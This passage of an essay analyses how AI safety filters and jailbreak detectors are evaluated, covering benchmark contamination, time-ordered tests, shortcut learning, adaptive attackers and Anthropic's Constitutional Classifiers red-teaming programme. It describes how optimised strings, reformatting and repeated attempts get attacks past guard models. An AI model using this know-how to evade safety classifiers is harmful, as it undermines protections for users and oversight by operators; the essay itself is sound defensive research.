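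The two sets also differ in their share of harmless prompts, which by Young's totals make up 500 of the 1,300 public prompts (38%) but only 10 of the 145 new ones (7%). A permissive filter gets nearly all harmless prompts right, so its accuracy drops on the new set even if it catches attacks equally well in both. Young reports each model's overall accuracy on harmless prompts, which allows an estimate of the share of attacks it caught in each set. The ranges below cover every possible result on the 10 new harmless prompts.

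| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks caught, public (estimate) | Attacks caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

(The entries in Young's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445. These estimates use the stated totals.)

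This correction barely changes Qwen3Guard's drop. It removes most of LlamaGuard's apparent 26-point drop, because LlamaGuard caught only about a fifth of the attacks in either set.

A harder problem for Young's explanation is that the new prompts differ in kind from the public ones. Many of the public prompts ask for something openly harmful or use a well-known jailbreak. The new ones are mostly polite requests with a professional or personal justification. In one, a student asks how ransomware works for a thesis, and in another, a customer asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard model's developer might reasonably consider some of these requests acceptable. A filter may therefore pass the refund request because it follows a different policy from Young's, not because its training data was contaminated.

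The study therefore changes both whether the prompts are new and what they are like. To separate these effects, researchers could write new prompts in the style of the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught those, memorised benchmark prompts would be an unlikely cause of the drop. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination and that a different type of prompt could produce the same gap. Either way, the high score on public prompts didn't predict performance on these new ones.

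An operator needs to know a filter's miss rate on new attacks and its false positive rate. The gap between its results on two test sets measures neither, and a filter that flags prompts at random has no gap. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are expected. But Granite caught about half the attacks in each set and classified only 66% of harmless prompts correctly, against 91% for Qwen3Guard.

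### Tests ordered by time

A deployed filter is trained on past data and applied to future data. Random splits ignore this order, so a filter can train on an attack from December and be tested on an earlier variant from March. Malware researchers ran into this problem years before language models had filters. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that realistic tests of malware classifiers should meet three conditions.

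- Every training example should be older than every test example. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training set. In real use, new families are unknown at training time.
- The harmless and malicious examples should come from the same periods. If all the malware is older, a classifier can learn to recognise old software, for instance by the absence of recently introduced Android functions.
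- The test set should contain a realistic share of malware. For Android apps, Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%, based on estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

They tested two published classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught):

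F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a random split and 10% malware, the malware classifiers DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

An unrealistically high share of malware in the data can hide this fall completely. With 90% malware in both the training and test sets, DREBIN still had an F1 of 0.94 in the time-ordered test, and MaMaDroid had 0.96. But at that share, a program that flags every app has an F1 of about 0.95 (precision 0.9, recall 1), so the high scores are no evidence that the classifiers could tell new malware from harmless apps.

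Piet and colleagues ran a time-ordered test on jailbreaks. No AI company publishes its traffic, so they reconstructed a plausible record of traffic from February to December 2023. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation of users choosing from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. Archived copies of the site preserve the vote counts over time. Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks for each day, partly in proportion to total votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known, and partly in proportion to how fast the votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trend. Another 900 come from forums and similar sites, after the researchers discarded many mislabelled examples by hand. Most of the jailbreaks did not include a harmful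 question, so the researchers added a different one to each of these, which stops a detector from succeeding by memorising the questions. The harmless prompts come from WildChat.

The detector whose miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months was a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the first month's data and then left unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks in the last month. That figure is uncertain because the average catch rate varied by around two percentage points between repeated training runs.

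The miss rate was probably higher than 5.5% for jailbreaks whose exploit (the reusable part of a jailbreak) was not in the training data. The simulated part of the dataset draws on only 76 distinct exploits, and popular ones recur for months. The December test prompts therefore mix exploits from the training data with ones that appeared later, and the 5.5% is an average over both.

Piet and colleagues also tested their detector on two types of attack that don't appear in the dataset, in which a program searches for text that makes a model comply. The detector caught 10% of the successful attacks of one type and 14% of the other, even though this version retrained itself every week. A test ordered by time includes only the new kinds of attack that arose in its period. In 2023, people on these websites mostly varied familiar role-play jailbreaks, so the slow decline is weak evidence of what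 happens when a different kind of attack appears.

The test period should be as long as the operator expects to leave the filter unchanged. The extended paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), describes software that can evaluate a classifier over a chosen window, such as the next three months. It also reports that performance may vary over time even when researchers retrain the classifier.

### A protocol for testing a filter

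These studies suggest a procedure that a developer can run before deployment, or that a buyer can ask for.

Near-duplicates need to be removed before the data is split, including prompts that share a template as well as exact copies. All prompts built on the same role-play story belong on the same side of the split. Holding out a dataset doesn't solve this, because copies of its prompts in other datasets stay in training. Fomin found that exact copies of harmless prompts appearing in more than one dataset made up 10.5% of the collection, and expects that removing them would widen the gap.

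The tester holds out whole datasets from training, then whole attack categories, then delivery formats, then the most recent period, and trains a new filter each time. To hold out a format such as encoded strings, the tester has to remove every encoded string from the training data, whichever dataset it comes from. The test set then needs both harmful and harmless encoded strings, because a filter that flags everything encoded would get a perfect score on harmful ones alone.

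The tester sets the threshold in advance, using validation data that comes from none of the held-out sources, and keeps it the same for every test. Every other setting is chosen the same way. Fomin chose which layer of each model to read partly by looking at the held-out results, which may slightly inflate those results. If the filter is a general language model instructed to judge prompts, the wording of the instructions must also be fixed in advance. Fomin tried four wordings with one model, and detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%, while the false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%.

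Each dataset needs its own miss rate if it contains attacks and its own false positive rate if it contains harmless prompts, along with the number of examples. Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless prompts. Akinrele and Gowda's test set from the same sources as their training data had only 40, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 2.5%, and a rate of 1% can't be measured. As a rule of thumb, if a filter flags none of n independent harmless prompts, its true false positive rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

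Most tests use a program to turn a filter's reply into a verdict. The program can fail without anybody noticing, so testers should check that it can read the format of the replies. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B classified 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly but allowed only 12.5% of them. For the remaining 38% or so, the program presumably couldn't interpret the reply as either verdict. Fomin dropped one version of a language-model judge because it never produced a readable verdict on adversarial inputs.

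A similar problem arises when a test counts only attacks that succeed, because a scoring tool then has to classify the guarded model's answers as harmful or harmless. If an attack asks for an encoded answer and the tool can't decode it, the tool may record a successful attack as a failure. Testers can check for this by giving the tool known harmful and harmless answers in every format in the test.

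None of these tests measures how a filter performs against an adaptive attacker, because nobody revised an attack after the filter being tested blocked it. Fomin warns that a filter whose performance differs little between cross-validation and held-out datasets may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

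## Why learning from past attacks does not carry over to new formats

### What training rewards

A filter learns by lowering its penalty on labelled examples, which machine-learning researchers call empirical risk minimisation. For n examples x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, the average penalty of a classifier h is

(1/n) × Σ penalty(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Any feature that separates the labels lowers this penalty, even one unrelated to harm. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in new data.

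A toy filter shows how this goes wrong. It has two cues, each 0 or 1. The format cue is 1 when a text has the layout of a known attack, such as a particular role-play story, and the intent cue is 1 when the text asks for something harmful. The filter flags scores above 0:

score = 3 × format + 1 × intent − 2

| Text | Format | Intent | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack | 1 | 1 | 2 | caught |
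| Ordinary harmless text | 0 | 0 | −2 | passed |
| Same intent in a new format | 0 | 1 | −1 | missed |
| Harmless text in the old format | 1 | 0 | 1 | wrongly blocked |

Suppose the training data contains only the first two kinds of text. The filter and a version with the weights swapped, 1 on format and 3 on intent, both classify all of it correctly. Both give old attacks a score of 2 and harmless text a score of −2, so they have the same penalty and the data gives no basis for choosing between them. But the swapped filter also classifies the last two rows correctly, with scores of 1 and −1.

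In practice, filters learn an attack's format more easily than its intent, because a copied layout looks the same every time while a harmful request can be worded in any way. If a small model fails to recognise the intent in a tenth of the training attacks, the format predicts the labels better, so training gives the format more weight.

Adding harmless text in the old format to the training data would break the tie, because each such example adds about 1.3 to the first filter's penalty and only about 0.3 to the swapped filter's.

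### The same errors in real detectors

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a test equivalent to the table's last row on activation probes. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and it correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same two datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

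Individual words also affected the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as one about how to kill a Python process.

The rewriting is imperfect. GPT-4o had instructions to pick similar-sounding replacements, one example being "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so the probes may partly have reacted to odd language. Training on just two datasets also makes format an unusually reliable cue. Still, when Wang and colleagues asked the underlying models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models got at least 96.5% right on each of four datasets. The models could evidently recognise harm that the probes missed. (The comparison leaves out the rewritten prompts, where it would have shown whether the rewrites read as harmless.)

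Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison for harmful requests in an unfamiliar format in *Beyond AUROC*. They put each of 850 different harmful requests into the same attack template and tested the resulting prompts with and without a machine-optimised string of text at the end. Their main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. They set its threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on real users' prompts.

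| Model whose activations MTK reads | Caught with the added string | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 11.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.8% | 6.7% |

On the two Llama models, the string alone makes the detector miss most of the requests. On Mistral the string makes no difference, and on Vicuna the detector misses most of the requests with or without it.

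### What theory guarantees about new data

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound on a classifier's error on data unlike its training data. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then applied to a new user. Write S for the distribution that the training data comes from, T for the new one, and H for the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all linear filters. Every classifier h in H then satisfies

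ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the classifier's error rates on the new data and on the old data.
- ½d(S, T) measures how far apart the two distributions are for classifiers of this type. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. The largest difference that any pair produces is ½d, which lies between 0 and 1.
- λ is the lowest combined error, on S plus on T, that any single classifier in H achieves.

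When researchers estimate d from samples, the bound gains a further term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The λ term covers the case where the filter can't read the new format at all. If every new attack arrives as a scanned image, no text-only filter can do well on both old and new data, so λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues note that we then can't expect training on the old data to produce a good classifier for the new data.

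The bound limits how high the error can go but does not predict the actual error, as the toy filter shows. Suppose half the prompts in both S and T are attacks, in the old format in S and in the new format in T, and the rest are ordinary harmless text. Both versions of the filter make no errors on S. A filter that uses only the intent cue makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0. The distributions share their harmless half and differ in the other half, so ½d is 0.5. The bound is therefore 50% for both filters. The original filter has exactly this error rate on T because it misses every new attack, while the swapped filter makes no errors there.

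Researchers can estimate d by training a second classifier to tell old items from new ones, which requires no labels for harm. If that classifier has error e on equal numbers of old and new items, ½d is roughly 1 − 2e. Strictly, it should be the best classifier from a somewhat richer set than H, but that classifier is usually too hard to find. The figures below assume an error of 1% on the old data and a λ of 2%.

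| Error in telling old from new, e | ½d | Upper bound on error (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0 | 3% |
| 45% | 0.10 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 53% |
| 2% | 0.96 | 99% |

When old and new data barely overlap, as in the last row, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 99%, whereas flipping a coin has an expected error of 50%.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) calls the bound very conservative and loose in many cases, because λ includes errors from both distributions. It offers an alternative bound, in which small values for all the terms are sufficient for good performance on the new data. A filter can still work when some of those terms are large.

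A filter may miss many attacks even when there is a tight bound on its overall error rate. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, a filter that passes everything misses them all but has an error rate of only 0.01%.

### Looking for shortcuts in a prompt classifier

Fomin, whose probes did much worse on datasets left out of training, also examined what the classifiers relied on. Single activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. These numbers are called features, and each ideally corresponds to one concept. For Llama-3.1-8B the list has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for an average token.

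Fomin then trained a linear classifier on these features and measured how much each weight depended on any one dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after retraining without dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

For example, suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.8 without the office emails, and 0.06 without one jailbreak dataset. The lowest ratio is 0.06/2.0, so its retention is 0.03. A real feature in the study had this retention. A negative retention means the feature counts as evidence of an attack in one classifier and of harmlessness in another.

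Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 highest-weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduces the share to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%. The share also rises from 25% among the top 20 features to 43% among the top 200.

Retention does not distinguish a spurious feature from a useful one that can be learned from only one dataset. Six of the shortcuts on Llama depend on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the examples of password extraction. A feature that correctly recognised these attempts would also lose its weight without Mosscap in the training data. Retention still seems to measure something real, because features with high retention also separated attacks from harmless prompts better and were active at more similar rates across datasets.

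Fomin next trained a classifier to name the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A classifier can therefore easily learn shortcuts based on the source. A two-way classifier with the same 3.4% error would put ½d in the bound above at about 0.93, making the guarantee nearly useless, although an 18-way accuracy doesn't convert directly into that bound.

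However, a filter that could use the source of a prompt may not actually do so. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts on Llama, the average AUC on held-out datasets with both attacks and harmless prompts fell by only 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. It rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. If the shortcuts caused the poor results on new data, removing them should have helped.

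Fomin attributes the result to other features carrying the same information, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. This explanation is plausible because a 43% rate among the top 200 features implies about 86 shortcuts, and the test removed only 14. But the result is equally consistent with many of the 14 being useful features that happened to depend on one dataset.

### Why the standard corrections failed

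If separate features carry the source and the harm, it should be possible to delete the first and keep the second. Fomin tried this with raw activations, which for Llama are lists of 4,096 numbers. A classifier trained to recognise 17 datasets supplied the 16 directions that best distinguish them. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, Fomin replaced each activation list x by

x′ = x − VVᵀx

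which removes everything that lies along them, and repeated the held-out tests.

Removing the directions that identify datasets lowered performance on held-out datasets by 1.75 points overall. Removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points on average over ten attempts, so the directions that identify datasets must also carry information about attacks. The effect of removing them ranged from a gain of 21.4 points on one collection of email injections to a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The overlap is partial, since by Fomin's measure 9.2% of the attack classifier's weight lay along the removed directions, against 0.4% expected by chance.

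Some of that overlap exists because many datasets in the collection contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. Removing a direction that identifies one of these datasets removes useful information about harm along with the shortcut.

Fomin tested six other corrections, five of them on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Correction | Change on held-out data, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a classifier that guesses the dataset | +0.4 |
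| Removing the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting datasets by 1/size | −1.0 |
| Weighting datasets by 1/√size | −0.5 |
| Balancing categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcuts to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be measured in accuracy, while the gap of about 8 points is measured in AUC, so one can't be subtracted directly from the other. None of the corrections comes close to closing the gap.

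The first correction, domain-adversarial training, follows from Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The model is trained to represent prompts so that attacks are easy to recognise but a second classifier can't tell which dataset a prompt came from. This is meant to shrink d. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that changing the representation also changes λ. In Fomin's collection, a representation that hides a prompt's source must also hide much of its label, so no classifier using it can do well. The method was unstable. It gained 13 points on one dataset and lost 9 on another, and Fomin found no settings that both raised overall accuracy and gave consistent results across repeated runs. Fomin's tuning was limited, so better settings may exist.

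Reweighting makes some training examples count for more, but it can't add harmless text in an attack's format if the data contains none. Class balancing could help even less, because Fomin's ordinary classifier already used it.

Paired examples address this problem more directly. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing, but not both. They then trained a small module to split a model's activations into two lists of numbers, one that should match when the goals match and one that should match when the framings match. They also penalized overlap between the lists, but deliberately did not push it to zero. Some framings only make sense with certain goals, so the two are always linked to some degree in a coherent prompt. They report better jailbreak detection across several model families. However, their detector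 looks for unusual framings, so its results still depend on how a prompt is presented.

### More examples or more kinds of example

A million more copies of the old attack would not change the toy filter, because the original and swapped weights would still have the same penalty. Attacks in a second format would help, because the intent cue would then explain more of the labels. However, a large enough model trained on ten attack formats could learn ten separate format cues, and it would then miss an attack in an eleventh. More formats help if the model can more easily learn what they have in common than learn to recognise each one.

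*Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) describes a bound on a model's error on new data when it is trained on several sources. One term in the bound measures how closely some mixture of those sources can match the new data. Mixing role-play prompts and encoded prompts in different proportions can match a wide range of traffic, but no mixture of the two contains a scanned page. Varied training data helps a filter handle such a format only if the filter represents it similarly to something in that data.

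Experiments on jailbreaks are consistent with this. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a detector could recognise an attack missing from its training data if the data contained another attack of the same kind. Training on one method that optimises strings of characters let it catch another such method, and the same was true of two methods that rephrase requests persuasively. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out whole types of jailbreak from training. Detection was nearly perfect for three types that were closely related to types in the training data. The AUC stayed very high in this test, but the miss rate at the decision threshold rose to 8%. Neither result shows that a detector will recognise an attack unrelated to any in its training data.

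*GuardNet* credits variety in the training data more strongly than its evidence allows. An early version of its prompt-injection detector had an F1 score of 0.46 on unseen data, so the developers added datasets with more languages and attack techniques. They then tried stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, on the expanded data. This raised F1 by only 0.048, and they concluded that variety was the key factor. But the added datasets also increased the number of examples, and this phase of testing used just 50 prompts, so one or two of them could account for the 0.048 gain.

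Tehabsim and colleagues did hold the number of MTK's reference prompts fixed. They replaced 200 of its 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts in the style of the attack family that uses an optimised string. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each time, they reset the threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%, and they averaged the results over three versions of the reference set.

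| Model | Target family: control | Target family: replaced | Other 11 families: control | Other 11 families: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

Changing the examples without changing the amount of data raised detection of the target family from almost nothing to 100% on two models. But detection of the other families fell on three of the four models, and on Mistral the change did not improve detection of any family. This trade-off may be specific to MTK, which flags prompts with an unusual pattern of similarity to the reference set instead of learning a direct rule for harm. The test also added a format the researchers already knew, so it measures coverage of that format rather than of a new one.

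Small errors in the data can also affect results. On Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues found three misformatted reference prompts that, to the detector, resembled the target family. Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUC for that family.

Researchers who detect AI-generated images have studied variety on a much larger scale, with a new image generator corresponding to a new attack format. Park and Owens (2024), in *Community Forensics*, collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators and found that detection improved as the number of generators in the training set rose, even when the generators had similar designs. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) had found that a conventional classifier trained on two kinds of generator instead of one did well on both but still did poorly on others.

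Training on more variety within one family can make a detector worse at recognising other families. In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026), a detector trained on more types of GAN, an older family of image generators, got better at recognising GAN images but much worse at recognising images from diffusion models, a newer family. The paper suggests that the detector had over-learned traces that GANs share. The toy filter would likewise over-learn the features that role-play stories share if it were trained only on ten role-play stories.

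In *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), adding about 14 million face images to the original 2.3 million made deepfake detection worse, lowering the AUC by 4.9% in relative terms. The new images came from a single collection. The paper emphasizes the balance and quality of the data, and how well different types complement each other, more than volume.

Variety among harmless examples may be just as valuable. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the view that deepfake detectors need millions of varied fakes. Its detector trained on 25,000 real images from 50 sources and an equal number of artificial fakes that a program made from those images. It reached an average AUC of 0.913 without training on any actual deepfakes. Gains levelled off at around 5,000 real images. For a prompt filter, the equivalent would be harmless text in many formats, including those attackers favour.

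It is unclear how far results on images apply to prompts, because image generators leave traces in their output that may have no equivalent in a harmful request written in plain words. A fair test on prompts could borrow the design of *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), which separately varies the number of sources, the number of speech generators and the number of samples from each. Researchers could train one filter on 10,000 attacks in a single format and another on 1,000 attacks in each of ten formats, with matching harmless text for both, then compare their miss rates on an eleventh format at the same false positive rate.

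## Attackers who change their methods in response to the filter

The attacks in a held-out test don't change in response to the filter. But when a deployed filter blocks a request, the attacker can change it and try again, so the filter's decisions affect which requests it receives next.

### Drift that ignores the filter and drift aimed at it

Some changes in the data would happen with any filter in place, or with none. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), a paper on drift in security data, writes the data at time t as a product:

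P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) × P_t(y|X)

The first factor is the mix of items that arrive, and the second is the probability of each label for a given item. For example, the mix changes when a school term starts and students paste in their homework, and the labels change when an operator prohibits requests it used to allow. Either change can be sudden or gradual.

Attackers cause a different kind of drift. According to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), only the malicious items change, the change depends on which filter is deployed, and it matters only if it makes that filter perform worse. A new filter affects which attacks are worth sending, unlike changes such as the start of a school term, which happen regardless of the filter.

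Retraining on recent data is a normal remedy for drift, but it is incomplete here because attackers can adapt to each retrained filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that learning methods built for drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier.

### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues therefore treat spam filtering as a game between a filter's operator and a spammer:

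1. The operator trains a filter on mail that nobody has tampered with.
2. The spammer, who knows the filter, finds the cheapest change that gets each spam message through, and makes the change if it is worth the cost.
3. The operator works out what the spammer will do and builds a new filter that takes it into account.

The operator gains from each correct decision and loses from each error. Measuring some features of a message may also have a cost, though for email it is negligible. The spammer gains when spam gets through and incurs a cost for each change, but can't alter legitimate mail. The spammer changes message x into x′ only if W(x, x′) < G, where W(x, x′) is the cost of the change and G is the gain from getting the message through.

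The filter is naive Bayes. It weights each word by how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and flags a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold follows from the operator's payoffs. In one experiment, the payoff was 1 for a correct decision, −1 for a missed spam message and −10 for a blocked legitimate message. With these payoffs, the operator should flag a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1.

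In an invented example, each changed word costs the spammer 1 and lowers the message's total by 0.5, and G is 20. A message that exceeds the threshold by 3.5 needs seven changes, which cost less than G, so the spammer makes them. A message that exceeds it by 12 needs 24 changes, which cost more than G, so the spammer sends it unaltered and the filter catches it.

The operator's best response is to recalculate how likely each message is to come from a spammer, given these changes:

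P_A(x′|spam) = Σ P(x|spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose legitimate and spam emails are equally common, and a certain message makes up 10 in a million legitimate emails and 1 in a million unaltered spam emails. The original filter passes it. If the easiest changes would turn another 100 in a million spam emails into this same message, the odds that it is spam become 101 to 10, and the new filter flags it.

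Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a mailing list with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. In one scenario, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. In another, the spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

| Filter and spam | Spam missed, of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Original filter, words added | 481 | 2 |
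| New filter, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Original filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| New filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

They also simulated ordinary drift by training the filters on this collection and testing them on a different one. Both filters did only slightly worse than when trained on the second collection, whereas a spammer who knew the filter got every message through.

The new filter's recovery depends on the spammer behaving as predicted. If the original filter would flag a message and the spammer could easily have disguised it, the formula assigns zero probability to spam arriving in that form, because the spammer would have disguised it. The new filter therefore blocks less legitimate mail, but a spammer who changes nothing can get through. The model also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*,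 call perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic and instead study how an attacker could learn enough about it to attack it.

The game does not necessarily reach a stable outcome. When Dalvi and colleagues repeated it for many rounds, with the spammer adding words to messages, the operator's payoff alternated between two values. The filter began to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. After a round without them, the filter stopped treating them as signs of spam.

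### Average error and worst-case error

A miss rate on a fixed test set is an average over attacks as somebody wrote them. Let miss(x) be 1 if the filter passes attack x and 0 if it doesn't:

average miss rate = (1/n) × Σ miss(xᵢ)

An adaptive attacker can pick the best version of each attack within a budget B, which gives

worst-case miss rate = (1/n) × Σ max miss(x′), over every x′ with W(xᵢ, x′) ≤ B

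The original spam filter missed 20% of spam on average (94 of 481 messages) and 100% in the worst case, against a spammer who could add 20 words. The new filter missed 93 messages, but the spammer had made those changes to fool the old filter, so 93 is not the new filter's worst case.

The worst case should cover only changes that leave the attack useful. A spammer has no reason to make an edit that stops an advertisement from selling anything. For a filter in front of a language model, nobody can list all the useful versions of a harmful request, so testers have to search for ones that pass. Any they find prove that the worst case is at least that bad, but finding none may only mean that the search was too short. Testing that adapts the attacks to the defence has defeated many defences that did well on fixed test sets.

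### One chance in a hundred, tried a hundred times

If each attempt passes the filter with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
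| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In this table, a tenfold lower miss rate means that the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts.

Real attempts are not independent. A filter normally gives the same text the same score, so if it blocks a request, it will usually block 100 copies of it too. Attackers also differ in skill. If one attacker in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the others have none, the average is still 1%, but a randomly chosen attacker succeeds within 100 attempts only about 10% of the time. The figure would be 63% if every attempt had an independent 1% chance.

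Attackers can improve their chances by learning from earlier attempts. If each of the first 50 tries has a 1% chance of success and feedback raises this to 3% for the next 50, the chance of at least one success is 87%. An attacker who finds a reusable method can apply it to further requests or publish it.

Rate limits slow attackers down but don't by themselves lower the eventual chance of success. At 20 attempts a day, 100 attempts take five days, which gives the operator time to notice them. Bans make attempts more expensive because the attacker needs new accounts. If the operator closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds on about 3% of accounts and needs around 33 accounts for a 63% chance of at least one success, so the cost of a new account matters as much as the filter's miss rate.

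Bans also affect innocent users. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, about 1.4% of people who send 1,000 harmless requests would get three or more false alarms, assuming false alarms are independent. In practice, some users will get more than others. For example, a toxicology student will set off a chemical-weapons filter far more often than most people. Neither measure restrains an attacker who can download the filter and test against it privately, as anyone can with Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

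### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published results for several generations of a filter tested against paid attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Like the Fable 5 biology classifiers, it learns from examples generated from a written constitution. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes requests across the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model discards any accidental refusals. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents attacks from descriptions of known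 techniques. Contractors supply a separate pool of harmless queries. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the constitution and generate new data without waiting to collect real attacks.

The system pairs an input classifier with an output classifier that reads only the answer. After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. A stop can't be undone, so the highest score so far determines whether an answer is stopped. Training on that highest score alone can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues start by training on each token's own score and gradually shift towards the highest score so far.

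To test a prototype, they invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and about 183 took an active part over two months. Participants were given ten harmful questions and a description of the system's design. The reward was up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to all or nearly all of the questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had met that standard, and try again.

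None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports combined.

On a random sample of prompts from the programme, the unguarded model gave a harmful answer to about 16%. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The unguarded model's rate is low, probably because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the filter.

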